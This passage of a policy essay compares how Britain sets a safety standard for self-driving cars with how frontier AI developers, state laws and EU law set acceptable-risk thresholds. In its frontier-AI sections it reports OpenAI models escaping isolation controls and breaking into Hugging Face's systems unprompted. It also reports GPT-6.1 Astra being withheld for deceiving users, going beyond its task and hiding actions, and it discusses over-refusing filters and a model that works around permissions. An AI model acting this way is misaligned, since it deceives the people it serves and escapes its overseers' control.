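### Eighty-four people in Leicester, Stirling and Acle

The government also commissioned six workshops with members of the public from a team led by DG Cities, the consultancy that had surveyed 1,000 people about how safe the cars should be. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes two workshops each for people from Leicester, Stirling, and the Norfolk village of Acle and its surrounding area. In each pair, one workshop was for drivers and the other for people who don't drive. In total,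 84 people took part.

Participants talked about road safety, watched a video about self-driving cars and questioned an expert. After the facilitators introduced the careful and competent benchmark, small groups sorted examples of driving and then discussed what evidence would convince them that a car met the benchmark. Participants also answered online surveys before and after the workshops.

The share of participants who thought the benchmark a reasonable way to judge a self-driving car's safety rose from 38 per cent before the workshops to 73 per cent afterwards. Most of the increase came from people who had been unsure, a group that shrank from 45 to 17 per cent.

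The facilitators had used a graph of driving quality to explain that "careful and competent" meant better than average, and people accepted the benchmark only once they understood this. The researchers also wrote that the benchmark's criteria would have to match "only the standard of the very best drivers", which is far stricter. In the example of the 100 drivers, 90 are better than average, but perhaps only five are among the very best. Some participants who supported the benchmark may have had this stricter standard in mind, but the draft requires only unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding driving.

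The phrase also meant different things to people with different experiences of the road. Most drivers at the workshops thought most British drivers were already careful and competent. None of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed, and they described impatient drivers and frequent crashes. In Stirling, some participants compared the benchmark to the top 5 per cent of drivers, while another thought half of all drivers met it.

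The participants agreed with the Law Commissions that the government should set the benchmark, and nobody suggested that companies should do it. Many raised commercial interests unprompted. When the second survey asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose records of real collisions and injuries. They expected the standard to stay the same or rise over time, and some feared that companies would cut corners once people had got used to the cars.

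The researchers acknowledge that the participants weren't a representative sample and that only 11 non-drivers came from the rural area, partly because of the journey to the venue in Norwich. They wanted to gather a range of views, not to find out what most people think, and they recommended testing the wording on a representative sample. The department can use the workshops to show what informed people might say, but the 73 per cent isn't an estimate of national support.

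### Acceptance or decision

Britain had held public dialogues on self-driving cars before. The department commissioned one in 2018 and published the results as the *CAV Public Acceptability Dialogue* (CAV is short for connected and automated vehicle). A later project, *The Great Self-Driving Exploration* (2023), let people try the technology as well as discuss it.

Jack Stilgoe and Tom Cohen were involved in two large public dialogues. In *Rejecting Acceptance* (2021), they criticised the assumption behind many such exercises that people who learn about a technology will come to accept it and then use it. They objected that this treats people as future customers instead of citizens, and treats the technology as finished when there is still time to change it. Stilgoe and Cohen argued that public dialogue can still change policy, but only if officials are open to changing their own ideas.

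The 2026 workshops partly fit this criticism. Their official aims included learning how far the principles reassured people about safety and producing recommendations for communicating them. The researchers suggested finding out which examples would be most persuasive and how to build local "buy-in". Parliament had already fixed the minimum standard, so participants could at most argue for a higher one. Several did, including a non-driver from the Acle group who was "halfway there" but wanted the benchmark a little higher. The department reported "moderate positive support" and chose the minimum standard.

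Still, the workshops influenced the draft. Participants described good driving in terms of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and leaving space for cyclists, and rarely mentioned casualty rates. The researchers recommended basing the principles on behaviour, and the department did so. The public therefore helped shape what kind of standard was set but had little say in how strict it was. A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot and make recommendations after hearing evidence, could have considered how much extra travel time or delay to deployment a safer standard would be worth.

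### Turning right on the Old Kent Road

Nobody in this process has directly decided how to trade journey time against injuries. The Highway Code tells drivers turning right across oncoming traffic to wait for a safe gap, but it doesn't say how many seconds that is. Driving examiners mark people down for hesitating too long as well as for pulling out too soon. A car that takes a five-second gap and one that waits for a seven-second gap might therefore both count as careful and competent.

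Careful drivers also turn right at difficult junctions rather than drive round the block, and no examiner would fail them for it. A standard based on their behaviour will normally allow a fleet to make the same turns. In the invented figures for the American left turn, a careful driver turning at a hard junction would save about 62,000 hours per expected injury. A council that required 200,000 hours would forbid that turn, but the British draft would probably allow it.

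The draft therefore contains a kind of exchange rate, implied by careful human driving. But nobody chose that rate, and software would turn it from a habit into a policy for a whole fleet, which is why Himmelreich wanted a political decision. The government avoids defending a new number by copying the habit, but leaves the choice that worried him largely unmade.

A company will have to decide how long its self-driving cars wait and which junctions they avoid, and the government will then have to decide whether their driving is careful and competent. The transport secretary has the legal power to authorise vehicles, but civil servants usually do the detailed work in a minister's name. Two government agencies, one of which runs the driving test, have already adapted the driving examiners' framework for self-driving cars. Its first use is for commercial pilot schemes, and the Department for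 Transport expects it to support authorisation later. These officials will have wide discretion, much as the Health and Safety Executive did when Parliament asked only for what was "reasonably practicable".

A collision during the consultation is an example of what officials may have to judge. On 27 June, a Waymo on the Old Kent Road in south London was trying to leave a queue of traffic and turn right into a side street when it collided with a motorbike coming the other way (O'Malley, 2026). One collision can't prove that the cars are dangerous, though many people who saw a photograph of the scene online took it as proof. It may not even show how the software would have driven alone, because the cars on test in London have safety drivers who can take over. But after a similar collision involving an authorised car, an official would have to ask whether a careful and competent driver would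 have pulled out, and reasonable officials could disagree about the answer.

### How the process meets the five conditions

Of the five conditions for a legitimate threshold, the British process best meets authorisation. Parliament set the minimum standard and left the rest to a minister who answers to Parliament. Congress decided much less when it let regulators define "adequate protection" from nuclear power. In the British process, the officials who decide what counts as careful, competent or disproportionate have weaker authority than Parliament or the minister.

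The department has also given public reasons that people can dispute. It published the case for the standard, the case against a numerical one and a summary of the objections. The most important omission is an estimate of how much delay a higher standard would cause, because the argument for the minimum depends heavily on that estimate.

The people exposed to the risk have had several chances to comment. The Act requires the minister to consult organisations representing road users, road-safety groups and self-driving vehicle businesses, as the transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Anyone could answer the consultation, and the department told people they needed no technical expertise. Separate workshops for non-drivers were a particularly good idea, since a group made up mostly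 of drivers would probably have said less about the dangers non-drivers face. But the people consulted had little influence over the level of the standard.

Protection for minorities is weaker, because the draft leaves room for some increase in the risk to a group. The process does better on revision. The yearly reports should show whether the cars are meeting Parliament's two aims, and a regulator will be able to penalise companies. But the draft has no timetable for raising the standard, even though the Law Commissions saw some appeal in requiring a percentage improvement every five years and the workshop participants expected the benchmark to keep up with the technology.

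### Since the consultation closed

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and by early December the government did not appear to have published its response or a final statement. Meanwhile, companies have moved closer to carrying paying passengers. *Driverless cars are a progressive cause* (O'Malley, 2026) reports that Waymo, the British company Wayve and the Chinese company Baidu are testing robotaxis in London, and that Wayve began taking passengers in September with a safety driver on board.

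On the day Wayve started, the GMB trade union called for a slower introduction to protect taxi and private hire drivers. O'Malley also cites reports from July that the team around the Labour politician Andy Burnham was more sceptical of the cars than Keir Starmer's had been, for similar reasons. There is also political pressure in the other direction. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026) complains that the minister Heidi Alexander claimed the technology would create 38,000 jobs without explaining how. Some respondents to the Law Commissions had feared that matters other than safety would sway ministers. A government can legitimately consider jobs, but a minister who changed the safety standard because of them would need to say so.

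Wolmar thinks there has been no informed national discussion of what driverless cars will mean. This criticism is too harsh about the safety standard, which has been through years of consultation, but fairer about employment and congestion. He prefers the approach of *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), an October report by the Transport Committee of the elected London Assembly. The committee found considerable uncertainty about the benefits that companies claim. It heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there and who questioned the companies' safety claims. The committee was not convinced that results from American cities would carry over to London's complex streets, and the department relies on some of the same American evidence.

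The committee also wants the government to give TfL power to license robotaxis. At present the government grants permits for automated passenger services, but it needs TfL's consent for a taxi-like service in London. TfL has promised guidance on how it will decide, and may consider whether a service fits local policy, which aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries from London's transport by 2041. TfL, which asked the Law Commissions for cars safer than a careful driver, could therefore refuse consent to a service that meets the national standard. This would give Londoners more control over the risks on their streets, although people from the surrounding counties also use those streets and don't elect London's mayor.

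MPs debated the regulation of driverless vehicles on 25 November. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, reports that the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that regulators would continue to monitor the vehicles once they were on the road. The Institute of the Motor Industry welcomed this but pointed out that the draft rules set no competence requirements for the technicians who repair the cars and recalibrate their sensors. After a bad repair, a car may no longer drive as carefully as it did when the minister authorised it.

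## Who sets the balance between capability and safety in frontier AI today

British ministers are deciding how safe a self-driving car has to be. No government has set a comparable standard for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide how much risk to accept from their own models, and the law mostly requires them to explain how they decide.

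### What a developer gives up for safety

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or add a filter that blocks them, but a stricter filter usually blocks more harmless requests too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives 1 million questions about computer security a month, and that 1,000 come from people planning attacks. A lenient filter blocks 800 of those questions and 5,000 legitimate ones. A strict filter blocks 950 dangerous questions and 50,000 legitimate ones. A developer that chooses the strict filter blocks 300 more legitimate questions for each extra dangerous one, an exchange rate like the hours saved per injury in the left-turn example. Some of the people refused will be trying to repair the flaws that attackers want to use.

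Testing for rare failures takes time. Testers have to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, and about 3 million to have the same chance of seeing one that occurs once in a million. If customers run 10 million tasks a day after release, the rarer failure will happen about ten times a day. But while the testers work, customers go without a better model and a rival may release one first.

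Safeguards also use computing power that could go into making models more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. If all of a company's work carried that overhead, the same computers would do about five-sixths as much. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). These changes followed an internal cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier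 AI, part II*.

### From tolerated harm to a limit on a model

A company or regulator can limit the harm it will tolerate from a model or the abilities it will allow the model to have. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be a risk threshold. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold sets what a model may be able to do before its developer must add safeguards or stop. Abilities are easier to test than risks, but they are an imperfect guide to risk, which also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well prepared society is.

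Koessler and colleagues describe how to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. The company first chooses the risk threshold. It then models the steps from a capability to a harm, and uses that model to find the level of capability at which the risk exceeds the threshold.

Suppose a company will tolerate $200 million a year in expected damage from extra cyberattacks that its model makes possible. It estimates that criminals will try to use the model in 200 attacks a year, that its safeguards will fail to stop half of these attempts, and that a successful attack does $20 million of damage. Let *u* be the amount by which the model raises an unblocked attempt's chance of success:

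extra expected damage = 200 × 0.5 × *u* × $20 million = $2 billion × *u*

The damage stays within $200 million if *u* is no more than 10 percentage points. The company can estimate *u* by asking people with similar skills to attack a copy of a business network, half of them with the model's help. If 10 per cent succeed without the model and 25 per cent succeed with it, the estimate is 15 percentage points and the model is over the limit.

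The company could then add stronger safeguards. If these let through only a tenth of the attempts, the extra damage is $400 million × *u*, and the limit rises to 50 points. The company therefore has two capability thresholds. It must add the stronger safeguards if the model raises the success rate by more than 10 points, and it must not release the model at all if the rise is more than 50 points.

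The estimates may be badly wrong. If criminals make 2,000 attempts instead of 200, the first limit falls from 10 points to 1. A trial with about 400 people would usually detect a rise of 10 points, but detecting a rise of 1 point would take about 30,000 people. A company that wants a looser limit can also choose convenient estimates, such as 100 attempts, which would double the first limit to 20 points.

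Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They still see a benefit in choosing the risk threshold early, because a company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable.

No test can show that $200 million is the right amount to tolerate. Whoever chooses it must weigh the model's benefits against its harms, and decide how much to spend on precautions and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Copying another industry's threshold doesn't avoid these choices. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. They call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds,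 but encourage companies to start experimenting with their own.

### The limits companies have set

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider severe risks intolerable. Twelve developers have since published safety frameworks, which are their rules on which risks they will test for and what they will do at each level. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed all twelve for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Four of the best-known developers set their limits as follows:

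| Developer | Basis of the limits | Who decides | How competitors can affect the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" levels of capability | Company leadership, after advice from an internal safety group | It may compare its safeguards with those of other developers |
| Anthropic (May 2025 version) | Levels of capability that require stronger security and safeguards | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | It might lower its safeguards if a rival with similar capabilities lacks equivalent ones |
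| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | It may justify a release by the small risk added to that from competitors |
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread damage from fraud | A leadership team | A limit applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" the harm |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't deploy a model with High capabilities until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. A model with Critical capabilities needs such safeguards during development too. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, or decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

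OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from certain kinds of attack. Both companies define how bad a harm must be, but neither states what chance of it would be too high. A company could publish the same definition whether it accepted a one-in-100 or a one-in-10-million chance of thousands of deaths.

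Three of the four developers allow themselves to consider how much risk they would add to the risk competitors already create, and Meta builds a similar comparison into its threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that under the framework OpenAI revised in April 2025, the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

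A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on a similar model deprive honest users of its help and prevent little harm. But comparing each new model with those already available can also let risk rise one step at a time. If each company may raise the existing risk by up to 10 per cent, ten releases at that limit would bring it to about 2.6 times its original level, even though every company followed its rule. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do so.

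Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. An earlier Google DeepMind framework gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, and named the internal councils that would review decisions. Google DeepMind removed the figure and the names in version 3.0. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Stelling and colleagues noted this change in an update to their evaluation and credited Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length, which Google DeepMind had not done. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was preparing another version of its framework.

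### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found that the model showed high levels of deception and tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the model also failed to tell people about some of its actions.

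OpenAI gave up a more capable product when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at doing tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" between keeping a model within the scope of its task and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle.

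Suppose a customer asks an OpenAI model to update a company's accounts, but the model lacks permission to open one of the files. An overly cautious model gives up, while an overeager one looks for a way around the restriction. A better-trained model might ask for permission, but if it asks about every small obstacle, the customer might as well do the work herself. Someone at OpenAI has to decide how often the model should stop and ask, and that decision applies to everyone who uses it.

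Earlier that month OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest capability threshold in its framework. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, explains that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI required stronger safeguards before release. It therefore released a model with a very dangerous ability but withheld the successor because of how that model behaved. Both decisions may have been right, because a capable model that stays within its instructions can be safer than a slightly more capable one that deceives its users.

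OpenAI's decision to shelve the model shows that a company will sometimes give up a product for safety without a regulator's order, but it is weaker evidence that companies will generally make this choice well. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to avoid selling an assistant that misled its customers, and it came under scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The delay was also short. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

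Outsiders are gaining more access to evidence about safety. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will independently evaluate its models' alignment (whether the models behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring. Their findings may make a poor decision harder to defend, but OpenAI's leaders will still decide what to release.

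### Scores for consulting anyone else

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 per cent on a criterion means the framework doesn't mention it, and 100 per cent means the framework meets the highest possible standard. Two researchers gave the first scores and two others reviewed them.

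One criterion is whether the developer consults the public or regulators about how much risk to tolerate. A full score requires both a structured process for consulting the public and conditions under which the developer must consult regulators. The table also gives scores for defining tolerable risk in words and for promising to stop if safeguards prove inadequate.

| Developer | Overall score | Defines tolerable risk in words | Promises to stop if safeguards fall short | Consults the public or regulators on tolerable risk |
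|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
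| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Even Google DeepMind's 10 per cent looks generous, since the company earned it by referring to "relevant high-quality research" and information shared through industry forums, neither of which involves the public or a regulator. The developers did much better at describing how they decide whether to release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 per cent. They have procedures for applying a risk limit but hardly any for consulting other people about what it should be.

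The overall scores barely reflect this gap. The consultation criterion carries less than 1 per cent of the total weight, so a developer could earn nearly full marks without consulting anyone.

Some of the zeros may be unfair, because Stelling and colleagues scored only published frameworks and gave no credit for private consultation. Governments are partly responsible too, because companies can't follow official guidance on tolerable risk if no regulator has issued any. But the companies could have asked the public. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which is a reason for caution about G42's third place overall, though G42 did no better than the others on consultation.

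### What American states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

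California's law defines the harms that make a risk catastrophic, including an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It doesn't specify how likely such an incident may be before a developer must hold a model back. A developer can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. The state therefore decides which harms developers must address and what they must disclose, but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

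A company can use one document to comply with the law and another to make its own decisions. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how it meets the requirements in California and Europe, but kept its separate Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. For example, an attack that killed 500 people would be well above California's threshold but below the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

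New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for such reports. A first violation in New York can cost up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue.

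The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court or regulator would have had to decide what was unreasonable, much as British courts did with "reasonably practicable". Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated amendments that brought the Act closer to California's approach of disclosure and reporting.

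Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can find that a company broke its own rules, but needs some other standard to judge whether the threshold the company chose is dangerously high.

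### "Acceptable" risk in European law

The European Union's AI Act gives public officials more power over developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, and those that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

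The code leaves the first decision about acceptable risk to the developer. A company that signs it has to define and justify its own criteria for accepting each systemic risk, allow a safety margin and proceed only if the risk is acceptable. But the Act lets the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, demand further safeguards if it has serious concerns about a model. The Commission can also restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. European officials can therefore overrule a company's judgement about a particular model, although the law gives no general figure for acceptable risk.

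The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 9 of the 2024 text requires measures that reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". The company that supplies the system initially makes that judgement.

Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino examined drafts of this rule in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023). They thought the Commission's proposal that companies reduce risks "as far as possible" was unworkable. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects four in every 100 qualified applicants, and another year's work would reduce that to three. The Commission's wording, read strictly, would require the extra year whatever it cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's version, which asked what was reasonable and so let companies weigh the benefits of a precaution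 against its cost. Because that weighing involves a value judgement, they also wanted detailed guidance from regulators and meaningful input from the people affected.

The final text requires companies to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" through design and development. This requirement doesn't settle how much a company must spend on feasible precautions.

Technical standards may fill some of this gap. European standards bodies, where industry experts do much of the work, are writing detailed specifications for high-risk systems. Once the Commission has recognised a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Carsten Orwat and colleagues argue that this leaves the standards bodies to make value choices, including how to measure risks to fundamental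 rights and what level of risk is acceptable.

Fairness in hiring, for example, can mean equal error rates or equal acceptance rates across groups. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants from one group are qualified for a job and 20 of 100 from another. A tool that made no mistakes would accept 50 and 20, so its error rates would be equal but its acceptance rates would not. To accept the same number from each group, it would have to reject some qualified people or accept some unqualified ones. The people who write a standard requiring one kind of equality make that choice for every company that follows it.

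## Whether the case for political choice carries over to AI developers

A developer that sets the filter on an AI model is much like a company that decides where its robotaxis turn left. The setting is effectively a policy because it applies to every conversation. In the earlier example, the strict filter blocked 300 more legitimate security questions for each additional dangerous one it blocked, and well-informed people can disagree about whether that is too many. The people at risk include hospital patients whose records criminals might lock. Many of them never use the model, yet a private company decides for them all. Himmelreich treated driving style as a political matter for similar reasons.

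### Caution in a chatbot and the risk of catastrophe

The case for political choice applies more strongly to some of a developer's decisions than to others. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take a painkiller after two glasses of wine. A cautious chatbot refers her to a pharmacist, while a more direct one answers the question. Most of the risk falls on her, and she can try another company's chatbot if she dislikes the answer. The case is stronger when a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack on a hospital, because the patients would bear the risk and couldn't avoid it by changing chatbots.

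*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the moral case for an organisation to hand a decision to a democratic process is stronger if the decision affects third parties, if those people can't easily opt out, and if the effects are large enough to justify the effort of running the process. The painkiller question mostly fails to meet the first two conditions. The decision to release a model that could help someone attack a hospital meets all three, and the paper gives safety thresholds for release as one of its examples.

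Voting on everyday caution could also let a majority impose its preferences on everyone else. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley criticises a view of democracy in which the majority holds the right values and minorities have to go along. If most people disliked violent fiction, a vote might stop a novelist's chatbot from helping her with a murder scene, although she harms nobody. A setting she could adjust, within legal limits that protect children and third parties, would serve her better. Ovadya and colleagues agree that individuals should make most such choices, but note that switching systems is often hard, especially when a company has built one into a device.

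Everyday failures are also common enough for a developer to measure their rate and try to reduce it. Catastrophes are too rare to manage this way, so it matters more who has the right to accept the risk of one.

### The charge against developers

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers now decide how many deaths are acceptable, and that this decision belongs to the public. In their view, a society should first decide how much risk it will bear, and engineers should then show that a system stays within that limit. No public body has set the limit for AI, so developers have set their own.

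Chauncey Starr, the engineer who tried to infer acceptable risk from accident records, thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with estimating the risks, and that giving experts the power to decide was a sign of autocracy. People can also count the same harm in different ways, as Starr saw, and no measurement can settle which way is right. For example, one person disabled for a year loses as many days as 365 people disabled for a day each, but many people would think the single long disability worse.

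Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military AI, but their argument about authority applies equally to a model on general sale. They overstate how democratic earlier regulation was when they say that Americans largely set safety thresholds through broad democratic deliberation. Congress never voted on the nuclear safety goals, and the one-in-1,000 guide for workplace chemicals came from a judge's example. Still, unlike AI developers, the nuclear regulators had a mandate from an elected legislature and no product to sell, and that difference is enough to support the argument about authority.

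The developers' best reply is that somebody has to decide before legislators do. A company with a finished model must release it, restrict it or hold it back, and each choice means accepting some risk or giving up some benefit. Its staff also know the model better than any official does. An essay published by Publix describes a more ambitious version of this defence, that only the large technology companies have the know-how, resources and speed to win an "AI arms race" against undemocratic rivals.

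The modest version is persuasive, but it gives a company only temporary authority. A passer-by is right to bandage an injured cyclist, but has to make way when the ambulance arrives. Similarly, a developer should state how much risk it is accepting, so that a legislature has something definite to overrule, and it should not try to stop the legislature from intervening. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers documents a process for setting its risk tolerance. They point out that a company with no stated tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, where outsiders can hardly examine it.

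Even so, AI differs from self-driving cars in ways that might make political choice less suitable.

### No human driver to compare with

British ministers could base their standard on a careful and competent driver, but developers of frontier AI have no agreed comparison. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, the world at an earlier date, their own previous model, or a competitor's model.

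The choice of baseline can greatly change the answer. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals was 1 per cent before capable AI, that existing models have raised it to 1.5 per cent, and that a new model would raise it to 1.6. The new model would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk from existing models, but the total increase since before capable AI would be 0.6 points, six times as much. European transport regulators use the principle that a new system should be no riskier than the state of the art, but in AI the state of the art may be a model that a rival released last month.

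Human performance is a poor alternative standard for acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West reject it because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. A model that makes fewer mistakes than a human analyst could still make the same mistake in thousands of offices on the same day.

Without a baseline, more depends on judgement, which gives people more reason to ask who is judging. The case for political choice is therefore no weaker, but a legislature's task is harder because it can't take a level of risk from ordinary behaviour. It would have to fix a point of comparison, such as the estimated risk in a particular year, and forbid companies to change it.

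### Risks that nobody can measure well

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to translate companies' thresholds into expected yearly harm. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate of $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. They also had to assume how many attacks a model would add and how well restricting access would contain them. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number.

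The $200 million limit in the earlier example is 0.04 per cent of $500 billion. Nobody could tell from worldwide damage whether one model had exceeded it, so a legislature would have to rely on the company's own estimates to enforce it.

Poor data weakens the case for voting on a numerical risk limit. It also makes Estlund's argument for democracy harder to apply, because nobody could easily check whether votes on AI risk do better than chance. Arguments from equality don't depend on the quality of the data.

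Experts also lose some of their advantage when they can't measure a risk well, because someone then has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. American and British law made that choice differently for workplaces. A legislature could make it for AI and leave the tests to specialists. Some of those tests may not need estimates of harm. For models that speed up AI research, for example, Anterola and colleagues base their proposed threshold on the observed rate of AI progress.

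### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly because engineers learned from accidents. Stelling and colleagues warn that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave little chance to learn. Some decisions are hard to reverse even without a catastrophe. Waymo can update its whole fleet remotely, but a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't get them back, and anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards.

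This difference weakens the case for political choice, at least in its simplest form. A council can offer a motorcyclist who loses a vote the chance to campaign and win the next one. That chance helps little if the harm is permanent, and people not yet born never had a vote. A bare majority therefore has a weaker claim to accept an irreversible risk on everyone's behalf than to decide about left turns. A chief executive's claim is weaker still, because her mistake would be just as permanent and fewer people would have had a say in it.

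A better procedure would make irreversible steps harder to take than reversible ones. For example, publishing the weights of a very capable model might need approval from two independent bodies. The procedure would also have to limit the total risk across releases, because small risks add up. If each release had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, 50 releases would bring the chance to about 5 per cent.

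Caution can also cause permanent harm. A patient may die while regulators hold back a model that would have helped researchers find a treatment. The nine residents faced a small version of this problem, because their two-thirds rule favored whichever option the city had made the default. A legislature that made "don't release" the default would also have to defend that choice.

### People outside the deciding country

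A motorcyclist in the city could vote for its council. But if the risk from an American model were spread evenly over the world's population, about 96 per cent of the people exposed would live outside the United States and would have elected neither Congress nor OpenAI's board.

This matters when Congress permits a risk rather than restricts one. Congress has the authority to stop a Californian company from releasing a model, because the company is subject to American law. But its permission is not a reason why a nurse in Brisbane should bear the risk. National democracy can therefore justify rules for developers, but it can't fully justify the risks that remain for foreigners.

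Other countries can respond by setting conditions for their own markets, as the European Union does. Those conditions protect their customers from a faulty product, but they don't stop a criminal elsewhere from using the model against a European hospital. The procedure therefore needs some agreement between governments. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, with a shared way of measuring it, that any company could exceed. Governments could also set stricter limits. Until such an agreement exists, a national regulator could at least give foreign deaths the same weight as domestic ones when it decides what to allow.

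### Rivals who may not obey

Developers say that their precautions depend on what others do. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic describing safety as "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind saying that its framework will protect society only if other organisations provide similar protection.

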